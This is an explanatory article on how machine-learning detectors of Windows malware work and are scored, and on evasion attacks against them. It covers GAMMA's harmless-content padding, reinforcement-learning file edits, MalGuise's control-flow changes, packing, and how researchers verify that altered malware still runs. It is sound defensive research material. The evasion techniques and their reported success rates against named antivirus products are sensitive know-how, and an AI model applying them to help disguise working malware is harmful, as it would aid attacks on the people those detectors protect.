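# Evasion attacks on machine-learning detectors of Windows malware, and the fair evaluation of pipelines that combine static and dynamic analysis

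## How Windows malware detectors work and how they are scored

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a computer. A malware detector is software that classifies a program as malicious or harmless, ideally before the program runs. Windows detectors used to rely mostly on hand-written rules, but they now also use machine-learning models, which learn from large collections of labelled examples to estimate how likely a new program is to be malicious. Part of the reason is that analysts cannot write rules fast enough to keep up with new malware. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AV-TEST Institute and Kaspersky each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Machine-learning models are vulnerable to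 evasion attacks, in which someone alters a malicious program until the detector classifies it as harmless, while the program still does its damage.

Vendors publish little about how their products work, so outsiders can hardly judge how well a commercial detector withstands such attacks. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the common assumption that these products work in stages, first checking for known patterns, then using one model to examine the file and another to examine what the program does when it runs. Researchers have built similar pipelines from publicly available parts. One is SLIFER, which Ponte, Trizna and colleagues presented in a 2024 preprint and published in *Computers & Security* in 2025. Suppose that SLIFER receives a file called setup.exe that nobody has examined before.

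### What is in the file

Like nearly every Windows program, setup.exe is a Portable Executable, or PE file. It starts with a small DOS program (the DOS header and stub), kept only for compatibility with old software. The DOS header ends with a pointer to the PE header, which gives the type of processor, the number of sections and whether the file is a program or a shared library. The "optional header" follows, and despite its name Windows needs it to load the program. It holds the size of the code, the address of the first instruction to run, and a list of pointers to tables elsewhere in the file. One of these tables is the import table, which names the functions the program uses from Windows and other libraries, such as the one that creates a file.

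The section table comes next and lists the name, position and size of each section. The sections follow and hold the file's content. Machine code is usually in a section called .text, while other sections hold data, icons or dialog boxes. More bytes can follow the last section without affecting how the program runs.

The format is less strict than this order suggests. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) notes that the part of Windows that loads programs ignores section names, which programmers choose only by convention. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) adds that almost everything after the DOS header can be moved, as long as the pointers still point to the right locations. Two files can therefore differ in many bytes and still behave identically.

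Packing takes advantage of this. A packer compresses a program and adds a routine that unpacks it in memory at run time, so that the file on disk shows little of the original code. Of the 67,000 malware samples in the main collection of Dambra and colleagues, 22% carried an off-the-shelf packer or a related protection tool. (They found no correlation between packing and how accurately models classified the samples, which is not what one might expect.)

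### Signatures

SLIFER's first stage compares setup.exe with about 2,700 signatures, which Ponte and colleagues gathered from open GitHub repositories up to November 2023. A signature is a hand-written pattern or condition that flags a file when it matches. These are in the language of YARA, a pattern-matching tool whose documentation describes a rule as a list of strings and a true-or-false condition on them. A harmless rule looks like this:

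```
rule HarmlessExample
{
    strings:
        $a = "text here"
        $b = { E2 34 ?? C8 A? FB }
    condition:
        ($a or $b) and filesize > 200KB
}
```

The rule flags any file larger than 200 kilobytes that contains either the words "text here" or a particular run of six bytes, where each question mark stands for half a byte that may take any value. Real rules use strings that an analyst found in a piece of malware and expects to find again in its relatives. (The language has a successor. When Alvarez (2025), in *YARA-X is stable!*, announced the finished version of a tool called YARA-X, he also put the original YARA into maintenance mode.)

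Signatures are fast, and an analyst can read one and see why it fired. But a rule that depends on an exact string fails once the string changes. A signature also gives a verdict with no degree of confidence, so a vendor has no threshold to adjust and can only make a set of rules stricter by adding, rewriting or deleting rules. Commercial products usually pair signatures with an allowlist, which holds fingerprints of files known to be harmless.

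### Two models that read the file without running it

If no rule matches, setup.exe goes to MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues designed to use only a file's raw bytes. Judging a program from its file without running it is called static analysis.

MalConv first replaces each byte with a short list of numbers learned in training. Using the byte's own value, from 0 to 255, would treat byte 65 as more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200, which need not be true in a program file. The network then splits the file into 500-byte windows and applies 128 filters to each. A filter is a learned pattern that responds strongly to some byte sequences and weakly to others, and a second learned quantity, the gate, raises or lowers that response. MalConv keeps only each filter's largest response across the file, and a last layer turns these 128 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

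Keeping only the largest response suits a format whose parts can move, because a telling sequence counts the same wherever it appears, but it discards most information about order and distance. The version in SLIFER reads the first megabyte of a file and pads shorter files with a special value, which works out to about 2,000 windows. Anything beyond the first megabyte has no effect on the score. Newer byte-level detectors use Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces that line of work back to MalConv.

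Should MalConv raise no alarm, the file reaches a model of a more traditional kind. It depends on features, meaning measurements that people chose in advance. Anderson and Roth defined them for EMBER, a public benchmark drawn from 1.1 million PE files, in eight groups:

| Feature group | What it records | Needs the PE structure? |
|---|---|---|
| General file information | File size, numbers of imports and exports, presence of a digital signature | Yes |
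| Header information | Time stamp, target machine, linker and system versions | Yes |
| Imported functions | Libraries and functions that the program borrows | Yes |
| Exported functions | Functions that it offers to other programs | Yes |
| Section information | Name, size and entropy (apparent randomness) of each section | Yes |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | No |
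| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in orderly and in random-looking stretches | No |
| String information | Number and length of readable strings, counts of paths and web addresses | No |

A model takes a fixed number of inputs, but a program can import any number of functions with any names. EMBER therefore uses feature hashing, in which a formula assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots (1,024 for functions and 256 for libraries). Unrelated names sometimes share a slot. The first edition represented each file as 2,351 numbers, more than half of which (1,024 + 256 = 1,280) described imports. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) reports that the second edition added a group for the data directories, the list of pointers in the optional header, which brought the total to 2,381.

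The model that takes these numbers as input is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Anderson and Roth used 100. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether a file has more than a certain number of imports or a section with entropy above some value, and then outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier ones left. The sum of their outputs is converted to a score between 0 and 1.

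This fairly plain method did slightly better than MalConv when Anderson and Roth trained both on the EMBER files. With false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, the trees caught just under 93% of the malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. Training the trees took three hours on a laptop, after twenty hours of feature extraction, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. Anderson and Roth caution that EMBER is a relatively easy data set. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of such products, had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had, so the test excluded doubtful cases.

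MalConv can score files that a parser cannot read, an advantage that accuracy figures do not show. To fill in the first five groups of the table, software must parse the file, that is, follow its pointers and interpret its headers. Malware often breaks the rules of the format, deliberately or through carelessness, and a parser may then stop with an error. Without features, the tree returns no score. MalConv needs no parser and accepts any sequence of bytes, so it always returns a score, though the score for a malformed file can still be wrong.

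How often the tree fails depends on the software that extracts the features, and that software has improved. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third version of the feature set, in which 88 features record the parser's errors and warnings, so the tree can use some of these failures as evidence. When parsing fails altogether, the software can still supply the byte counts, the string statistics and a few general facts about the file. Failure on malformed files is therefore a limitation of the older tools, including SLIFER's, rather than of decision trees themselves.

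### Running the program

Dynamic analysis examines what a program does when it runs. The detector runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated machine) or an emulator (software that imitates Windows) and records its actions, including the system functions it calls, the files it opens or changes, its network connections, and its changes to the Windows registry. This helps against packing and file modification, because a packed program must unpack its original code before running it, and rearranging a file's bytes need not change its behaviour. But running a program takes far more time and computing power than reading it, and a run can crash or end before the malicious part begins.

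For this stage, SLIFER uses an emulator called Speakeasy and passes its report to a model called Nebula (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, *Nebula*, 2023). Nebula treats the report as text, but the text is full of accidental detail such as random file names and one-off addresses. In one set of Speakeasy reports, the raw text contained close to 8 million different words. Keeping only the records of function calls, files, network and registry cut that to about 2.5 million. Nebula then replaces exact values with general labels, so that a particular internet address becomes "public address", and a Transformer turns the cleaned text into a score. SLIFER uses the released model unchanged. It was trained on about 75,000 samples from January 2022, which included seven types of malware and about 25,000 harmless programs.

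### One model for everything, or several in a row

Detectors can combine static and dynamic information in two ways, which behave differently enough that a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

A fusion model combines static and dynamic information about every program into one score. Dambra and colleagues tested models of this type. The features in their table add up to about 30,000 static ones, such as strings and imports, and about 90,000 dynamic ones, most of which concern files and processes. Quo Vadis, which Ponte and colleagues compare with SLIFER, is also a fusion model. It processes static and dynamic data in separate networks, and a further model merges their results. A fusion model can reach a confident verdict by combining a weak static clue with a weak dynamic one. But every program has to run in a sandbox or emulator, including those that a signature would have caught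 at once.

A sequential pipeline such as SLIFER runs the fastest tests first. Ponte and colleagues estimated in 2026 that signatures take hundredths of a second per program, static models take fractions of a second, and dynamic analysis often takes several seconds. SLIFER stops at the first stage that raises an alarm and labels the program malicious. A program reaches the emulator only if the signatures, MalConv and the EMBER tree raise no alarm. If a stage crashes, SLIFER moves on to the next one. It classifies a program as harmless if no stage raises an alarm.

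Any stage can flag a program as malicious, but no stage can clear one, so every harmless program that triggers no alarm goes through the whole pipeline, including the emulator. The stages' scores are not combined. If MalConv, the tree and Nebula each give setup.exe a slightly suspicious score that is below their cut-offs, it passes. Other sequential designs give the static model a second, lower cut-off, below which a program counts as harmless and the analysis ends. This saves time, but it also lets an attacker avoid the later stages by getting a program's static score below that cut-off.

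### Counting hits and false alarms

Up to now a "score" has been a number between 0 and 1. To act on it, a detector needs a threshold, the score at or above which it raises an alarm. Take an invented test with 1,000 malware samples and 4,000 harmless programs, and the same model at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Malware flagged | Malware missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
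| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 4 | 3,996 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of malware that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless programs that it flags. At the lower threshold, the detector flags 950 of 1,000 malware samples, a detection rate of 95%, and 40 of 4,000 harmless programs, a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives this model a different operating point, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

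Precision starts from the alarms instead. Of the 990 alarms at the lower threshold, 950 were right, so precision is 96.0%; at the higher one it is 99.6%. F1 folds precision and detection rate into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 95.5% at the lower threshold and 94.5% at the higher, so the lower threshold scores better even though it produces ten times as many false alarms. Someone who has to deal with those alarms may well prefer the higher threshold. F1 also does not count the harmless programs that the detector correctly let through, which are in the last column of the table.

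A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right. In the EMBER test, a threshold of 0.871 gave the trees the result described earlier, just under 93% detection at less than 0.1% false alarms. A lower threshold raised detection above 98% at less than 1% false alarms. A set of signatures has no threshold, so it gives a single point.

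Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector. This can mislead for malware, because people would want to use a detector at false-alarm rates below 1%, and those rates contribute at most 0.01 to the area. In the EMBER test, the trees and MalConv had areas of 0.9991 and 0.9982, but each missed 7 to 8% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (arithmetic).

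Because one alarm is enough for the SLIFER pipeline to flag a program, adding a stage can raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but can never lower either. Three stages that each flag 1% of harmless programs will together flag between 1% of them, if they all flag the same ones, and 3%, if no two stages flag the same one.

All of these numbers depend on the files in the test. Ponte and colleagues used two collections for SLIFER. The older one, D1, has about 5,000 malware samples from VirusTotal, all from before 2018, and 3,446 harmless programs from GitHub and clean Windows installations. By our calculation, downloaders and "grayware" (unwanted software such as adware) make up more than half of its malware. Ponte and colleagues defend the imbalance by arguing that nobody controls which threats arrive in practice. The newer one, D2, dates from April 2022 and has 17,500 malware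 samples, 2,500 from each of seven types, and 10,000 harmless programs.

Neither collection is a fully neutral test. EMBER's files are dated through 2017, so the malware in D1 may well resemble what the two static models were trained on. D2 comes from the same public release as Nebula's training data, but dates from three months later. Malware also makes up about 59% of D1 and 64% of D2 (calculated), far more than on an ordinary computer. Precision falls as malware becomes rarer, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

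The rarity of malware also largely explains why vendors fear false alarms. A company that scans a million harmless files at a false-alarm rate of 1% gets 10,000 false alarms, and at 0.1% it still gets 1,000. Each time, the product may have blocked or deleted a legitimate program on a customer's machine, and somebody has to investigate. Ponte and colleagues (2026) write that false alarms cause financial and reputational damage, and they treat allowlists as essential for that reason. Trizna and colleagues evaluate Nebula at one false alarm per thousand harmless programs because they consider very low false-alarm rates crucial for any detector in real use.

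## What makes an altered program an evasion attack

Suppose that setup.exe is ransomware and that MalConv gives it a score of 0.97. Someone changes part of the file and submits it again, and this time the score is 0.31. That looks like a successful evasion, but the change may also have broken the program, in which case the detector has let through a file that cannot hurt anyone. An altered program counts as an evasion attack only if it meets three conditions:

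1. The detector flagged the original and does not flag the altered version.
2. Windows can still load the altered file and start it.
3. The altered program still does the harm that the original did.

Whether an altered program meets the first condition depends on the detector's threshold as well as its model. If a change lowers the program's score from 0.97 to 0.6, the program evades a detector with a threshold of 0.9 but not one that uses the same model with a threshold of 0.5.

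The other two conditions can fail separately. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) requires that the altered file respect the PE format, run, and stay malicious. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes files that satisfy the format but do not run from files that run but no longer perform their malicious actions. Researchers broadly agree on these requirements but differ much more in how they check them, and some do not check at all.

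### Changing numbers and changing programs

The EMBER tree receives 2,381 numbers that describe setup.exe, not the file itself. An attacker could therefore change only the numbers, looking for a combination that the tree scores as harmless. This is a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack changes the program itself, which in turn changes the numbers.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) express the difference mathematically. Let φ be the procedure that turns a program z into a list of features x, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a change δ for which the classifier labels x + δ harmless. To use that result in a real attack, the attacker needs a working program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, and there is usually no way to calculate one. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping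 problem.

Often no working program matches an altered feature list. Some features depend on each other. If the byte histogram gives each byte value's share of the file, the 256 shares must add up to 1, so no file can match a list that raises one share without lowering another. Other lists describe a possible file but not working ransomware. Ransomware has to open and overwrite files, so a list without the imports for doing that may look harmless, but deleting those imports from setup.exe would stop it from working unless someone also rewrote the code to find the functions another way. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that removing an import requires the source code, which people who buy ready-made malware may not have.

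Real changes to a program also have side effects. Adding a section increases the section count, but it also changes the file size, the headers and the byte counts. Pierazzi and colleagues write these side effects as η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of the intended x + δ. An attacker can rarely work out η beforehand, and it can raise or lower the classifier's score.

They also prove that a feature-space attack is a necessary condition for a real one, because if no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, no change to the program will. They prove that it is sufficient only if the attacker can produce any permitted feature change by changing the program. This is roughly true of images but rarely true of software. A high success rate in feature space therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone can make malware that exploits it.

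Attacks on image recognition also differ in that they usually have to be small, so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing. Gimenez and colleagues observe that nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a large change can be as useful to the attacker as a small one. The attacker is limited instead to changes that leave the program working. If those changes are all additions, a count such as the number of sections can go up but never down. A byte value's share of the file is less dependable, because it falls when the added text does not contain that value. Gimenez and colleagues use the asymmetry in counts to build a detector whose score never falls when these counts rise, so additions cannot make a flagged program look harmless.

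### Why a PE file has room for changes

To run a program, Windows follows the file's headers to the parts it needs and ignores much of the rest. Among static detectors, MalConv processes every byte in the first megabyte, and the EMBER tree takes statistics over the whole file. An attacker can therefore change a detector's score without changing what runs by editing parts of the file that the detector uses but Windows ignores.

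The format contains several such places. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) explains that only two items in the old DOS header still matter to a modern program, the two-byte marker at the start and the pointer to the PE header. Sections must begin at regular intervals, so compilers fill the gaps between them with zeros that the code never uses. Windows does not load the bytes after the last section into memory. A program may also contain whole sections that its code never refers to.

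Demetrio and colleagues call changes of this kind structural. They call changes behavioural if they alter the instructions that run but are meant to leave the outcome the same, for instance by replacing an addition with the subtraction of a negative number. Packing is also behavioural, because the unpacking routine adds instructions that run.

Any of this space may be in use, though. Some malware keeps data it needs in the bytes after the last section, and some breaks the rules of the format in ways that Windows tolerates. A change that is safe for an ordinary program can stop such malware from working.

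### GAMMA: harmless content at the lowest cost

GAMMA, the attack that Demetrio and colleagues introduced, adds content from harmless programs to a piece of malware. It either appends the content to the end of the file or puts it in new sections, and the program never executes it. The question is how much to add and from where, which they state as an optimisation problem:

minimise F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ × C(s), with q ≤ T

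Here x is the original malware and s is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number gives the fraction of one harmless section that the attack adds, so 0.4 means the first 40% of that section's bytes. The program with those additions is x ⊕ s, and f(x ⊕ s) is the detector's score for it. C(s) is the number of bytes added, and the weight λ sets how much each added byte counts against the attacker. The number of queries the attack has made to the detector is q, and T is the maximum allowed.

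Demetrio and colleagues include the size penalty, even if large changes take the attacker little effort, because simple checks without machine learning can easily spot a very large file or one with a great many sections. The penalty also tends to set most of the numbers in s to exactly zero, so the attack draws on a few harmless sections rather than a little of each one.

In an invented example, adding 900,000 bytes to setup.exe lowers its score to 0.30, while adding 200,000 bytes lowers it only to 0.60. If λ is one millionth, the totals are 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20 and 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. Minimising the total therefore selects the smaller addition, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still flags that version. If λ is a thousand times smaller, the totals are 0.3009 and 0.6002, which selects the larger addition, and that version evades the detector. The formula trades evasion against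 size, so a heavy size penalty can favour a program that the detector catches.

GAMMA assumes that the attacker sees only the detector's output and so cannot calculate the gradient, which is how the score responds to a small change in each number of s. With the gradient, the attacker could choose changes that lower the score. Even a full copy of the EMBER tree would not give the attacker a useful gradient, because the model consists of yes-or-no tests. A small change to a feature usually changes none of the answers, so the score stays the same until a feature crosses one of the cut-offs, and then it jumps.

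A genetic search needs only the detector's outputs. It starts with random lists s, tries each one on the detector, and keeps those with the lowest F. It then makes new lists by combining parts of the survivors and occasionally changing a number at random, and repeats these steps until F stops improving or the queries run out. The search can also work when the detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless" instead of a score. In that case, GAMMA assigns an infinite F to every flagged version and reduces the size of the versions that evade detection.

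Demetrio and colleagues tried GAMMA on 500 malware samples. These are the detection rates after about 500 queries per sample, with the average amount of added content, at the weakest and strongest penalties they tested:

| Detector and change | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER tree, appended content | 28%, 941 KB | 52%, 302 KB |
| EMBER tree, new sections | 14%, 1,227 KB | 57%, 356 KB |
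| MalConv, appended content | 6%, 927 KB | 63%, 298 KB |
| MalConv, new sections | 4%, 935 KB | 39%, 359 KB |

Random bytes had little effect, so the content's harmless origin matters as well as its amount. Under the weakest penalty, adding new sections worked better against the tree than appending content. Demetrio and colleagues attribute this to the extra entry in the section table, which changes more features. If so, this side effect helped the attacker. But adding new sections also added more bytes, and the advantage disappears under the strongest penalty.

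### From learned edits to changes in program structure

Some of the early work operated only in feature space. MalGAN, which Hu and Tan published in 2017, learned which imports to add to a malware sample's features. It reportedly evaded its target detector every time, but Demetrio and colleagues note that it produced no actual malware.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, did change real files. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the actions were changes to a PE file, such as renaming a section, adding an unused import or packing the file, and the reward came only when a decision-tree detector stopped flagging the result. The program could make up to ten changes to each file. After 50,000 practice changes, Anderson and colleagues tested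 it on 200 new samples from each of four malware collections and compared it with changes picked at random:

| Malware collection | Learned choice of changes | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| General (VirusShare) | 24% evaded | 23% evaded |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Learning added between one and three percentage points. Each test used at most 200 samples, so one point is at most two samples, which could easily be chance. The more important result is probably that random changes alone (last column) got about one sample in ten, and sometimes almost one in four, past a detector that raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs.

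Later attacks changed the structure of the code. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented one called MalGuise, which mainly targeted two detectors, MalGraph and Magic, that use a program's control-flow graph. Each node in this graph is a block of instructions that run one after another, and each link is a possible step from one block to the next. Adding content at the end of a file doesn't change the graph. MalGuise divides blocks at the points where the program calls a function, and adds instructions whose effects cancel out. The program should then do the same work, but with new nodes and links in its graph.

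MalGuise uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose where to make these changes. The search tries sequences of changes and focuses more on those that have lowered the score so far. When Ling and colleagues left out either the new links or the extra instructions, the attack's success rate against the two graph-based detectors fell below 5%.

They tested the full attack on 10,000 malware samples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it succeeded on 97.5% of the samples flagged by MalGraph and 99.3% of those flagged by Magic. Against MalConv, it succeeded on only 34.4%. This rose to 97.8% after they restricted the added instructions to the 25 kinds that had appeared most often in earlier successful attempts. More than 98% of the successful samples needed changes to at most four blocks.

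Ling and colleagues also tested MalGuise against five antivirus products with 1,000 samples. Its success rate was 11.3% against Kaspersky, 32% against ClamAV, 36% against Comodo, 49% against McAfee and 70.6% against Microsoft Defender ATP. The range they highlight takes its lower end from the unrestricted version of MalGuise and its upper end, 74.97%, from the version restricted to 25 kinds of instruction.

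Other attacks have lost more of their effectiveness when used against products. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes a 2024 attack by Kozák and colleagues that evaded a decision-tree model 53.84% of the time but leading antivirus engines only 2.31% of the time on average. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), most of the ten leading products also resisted the altered samples fairly well. An attack's success rate against one research model is poor evidence of how well it will work against a product, and the figures for Microsoft and Kaspersky suggest that results for one product are not a reliable guide to another.

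Attacks on code structure have continued to improve. *PhantomCall* (September 2026) presents an attack that alters which functions in a program call which others. It reports success rates of 85 to 100% on malware from 2025 against MalConv, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Two earlier attacks had each succeeded at most 2% of the time against SAFE+GNN. Further training on altered samples reduced PhantomCall's success to between 26% and 83%, depending on the model. Rules written to detect traces of the attack caught every altered sample, but they also flagged between 9.5% and 17.4% of harmless programs, too many for any vendor to accept.

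### Hard cases

Packing is the oldest way to change a program's appearance. It normally leaves the harmful behavior intact, so whether a packed sample counts as an evasion attack depends on the first condition, the detector's verdict. In the 2018 experiments, packing with the common tool UPX was the most frequent successful change in three of the four collections. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malware samples and 1,000 harmless programs with UPX, however, the scores from MalConv and the EMBER tree went up. They suspect that the training data contained many packed malware samples and few packed harmless programs, so the models had learned to associate packing with malware.

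Whether an altered program evades a detector also depends on the detector's threshold. Ling and colleagues found that packing with UPX got 3.3% of samples past Magic at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 39.8% at a rate of 0.1%, where the threshold is higher. The same packed file can therefore be an evasion attack against one detector and a failed attempt against another, or against the same model with a different threshold. A detector that flags packed malware is not necessarily robust. If packing also raises its scores for harmless programs, some of its apparent resistance comes with more false alarms.

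A sample that runs but behaves differently is harder to classify. If the altered setup.exe opens a window and never encrypts anything, it fails the third condition, and a detector that lets it through is arguably correct. It passes if it still encrypts every file after some pointless extra steps, because the condition concerns the harm and not the exact sequence of actions, which attacks on behavioural models deliberately change. If the original stole passwords and spread to other computers, but the altered version only steals passwords, the condition can't be applied until someone specifies which harm has to survive.

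No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count two programs as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a chosen set. Under this definition, a claim that altered malware still works is only as strong as the tests used to check it.

The third case is a sample that the detector missed before anyone changed it. The altered version may be dangerous and may well get past the detector, but the attack did not cause the miss. Spencer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*, therefore planned to check first that MalConv flagged each of their samples. Anderson and colleagues skipped samples that their detector had already missed, and Ling and colleagues count success only among malware that the target detector flagged before alteration.

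The choice can change a result considerably. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malware samples, and an attack gets 300 of those 900 through while the other 100 remain undetected. The attack's success rate is 300/900, or 33%, but the detector now misses 400 of 1,000, or 40%. GAMMA's figures are of the second kind, which includes samples missed before the attack. Demetrio and colleagues drew their 500 samples at random from a collection in which MalConv, at the threshold they used, had flagged only 69% of the malware before any attack. MalConv's detection rate of 6% is therefore a fall from roughly 69%, not from 100%. The tree started from 95%, so the attack accounts for a much larger share of its misses.

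### How researchers check that the malware still works

Many researchers argue, without testing, that a program must behave as before if a change affects only bytes it never uses. Demetrio and colleagues take this position for GAMMA and count it as an advantage, because running every candidate in a sandbox is slow. They say that an earlier attack, which ran its samples at each step, took almost four minutes for 100 queries, and that GAMMA could make 1,400 in the same time. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) mentions another attack, MDEA, whose samples were also not tested.

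Changes that should be safe by construction can still break a program. Anderson and colleagues also chose such changes, but when they ran ten of their evasive samples in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly. Ten samples are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and some of the changes, such as editing the import table, were riskier than adding unused bytes. But they suspected general causes, namely that some malware uses the file format in uncommon ways or deliberately breaks its rules.

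When researchers do run a test, it may show much less than preserved harm. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews the practice for Android apps, where many studies checked only that an altered app would install, often on a small number of samples, and others checked that it would start without crashing. The same gaps exist for Windows programs:

| Check | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
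| Argument from the file format | The change should not matter | Malware that uses the format in unusual ways |
| File loads or installs | The file is not badly damaged | Crashes and lost behaviour |
| Program starts | It does not crash at once | Loss of the harmful part |
| Recorded actions resemble the original's | Much of the behaviour survives | Random variation, and harm that appears in neither run |

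Ling and colleagues used the last kind of check on MalGuise. They took a random tenth of the samples that had evaded each of the three research models and ran the original and altered versions in a sandbox. They recorded the sequence of system functions each version called, counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divided by the length of the longer sequence. This gives a distance between 0 (identical) and 1.

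Malware often acts partly at random, so the distance between two runs of the same file is rarely exactly 0. Ling and colleagues therefore ran every original twice and set their limit at the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two runs. An altered sample passed if its distance from the original was below that limit. Between 91.7% and 93.5% of altered samples passed, depending on the detector and its false-alarm rate. For MMO, an earlier attack that rewrites code throughout a file, between 39% and 51% passed.

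Counting only the samples that kept their behaviour changes the comparison between MalGuise and MMO. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 97.8% of MalGuise's samples and 52.3% of MMO's evaded MalGraph. If the samples tested for behaviour are typical, multiplying these rates by the share that kept their behaviour gives about 90% for MalGuise and 26% for MMO. The antivirus results can't be corrected this way because Ling and colleagues report behaviour tests only for samples that evaded the three research models.

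They also examined the failures by hand and found two main causes. Some malware stored working parts in the bytes after its last section, and the attack had disturbed those bytes. Other malware contained junk code that did not return from function calls in the normal way. The first cause also raises some doubt about GAMMA, because it too can add sections and nobody ran its samples to check whether they still worked.

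A single limit for all programs is fairly lenient because the most erratic originals determine it. A program that normally behaves almost identically on every run could lose a good deal of its behaviour and still pass. Running each program several times would help separate real damage from random variation. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on behavioural models, ran every original and every altered sample five times.

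Repeating the test does not help with malware that recognises a sandbox and stays inactive, which Demetrio and colleagues describe as common. Neither the original nor the altered version does anything, so their records match almost perfectly. *PhantomCall* reports that 86 to 97% of the evasive samples it evaluated kept their malicious behaviour in sandbox tests. That figure is convincing only to the extent that the originals did something malicious while the sandbox was recording.

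## What dynamic analysis sees, misses and costs

Researchers run altered malware in a sandbox to check that it still works, and dynamic detectors use a similar run to decide whether a file is malicious. If setup.exe reaches SLIFER's emulator, the verdict depends on what the program does during the run and how much of that the emulator records.

### From a run to a score

Suppose that setup.exe, still ransomware, looks up the computer's name, contacts a server, lists the files in the user's folders and then overwrites them one after another. It has to call Windows functions to do any of this, and the monitoring software records each call, often with its arguments and result. When the run ends, the software writes the calls and the program's other recorded actions into a report.

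There are several ways to turn such a report into numbers for a model. Nebula splits the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ponte and colleagues trained a version of Nebula for OBELISK, the pipeline in their 2026 study. That version has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and passes at most 512 tokens per report to the Transformer that produces the score.

Trizna (2022), in *Quo Vadis*, kept only the names of the functions each program called, in order. The reports contained 2,822 different functions. Trizna gave each of the 600 most common its own number and the rest one shared number, then cut or padded every sequence to 150 calls. The 100 most common functions accounted for more than 95% of all calls, but extending the list to 600 raised F1 from 97.1% to 97.6%, perhaps because programs that make few calls tend to combine them in more unusual ways.

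Dambra and colleagues use features that don't capture the order of events. Most record whether a program touched a file or started a process with a particular name. Others are counts, such as the number of registry keys written, or measures of how random the program's file names look.

Each method loses some information. If setup.exe makes 150 unimportant calls before it encrypts anything, a model that takes only the first 150 calls receives no evidence of the encryption. A count of overwritten files would reflect the encryption, but would not show that the program contacted a server beforehand.

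Even a complete record of a program's behaviour can be hard to judge. Backup software opens and rewrites thousands of files, and installers change the registry, much as malware does. Ponte and colleagues add that most events in a report are noise, and that heavy cleaning can make different behaviours look the same.

### Sandboxes and emulators

Dambra and colleagues used a sandbox, a virtual machine running Windows 10. They installed popular applications and filled the disk with ordinary files to make it resemble an office computer. Each program ran on a fresh clone with its own isolated network and full internet access. In a test on 1,000 malware samples, the monitoring software increased run times by 125% on average and by as much as 206%.

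An emulator doesn't need a copy of Windows. It imitates the processor and handles the program's calls to Windows functions itself, so there is no virtual machine to start or clean up. But Windows has an enormous number of functions, and an emulator supports only some of them.

| | Sandbox | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the program runs on | Real Windows in a virtual machine | Software that imitates parts of Windows |
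| Fidelity | Closer to a real computer | Depends on which functions the emulator supports |
| Time per program | Up to 5 minutes (Dambra and colleagues) | 12.2 seconds per report on average (Trizna) |
| Common failures | The program stays inactive, waits for a user or cannot reach its server | Invalid memory access, an unsupported function, or the program's defences against analysis |

Dambra and colleagues' final collections contain 118,111 programs. Running each for five minutes on one virtual machine would take up to 410 days, so they used clones of the machine. Emulation takes much less compute but crashes often enough to affect the results of a whole pipeline.

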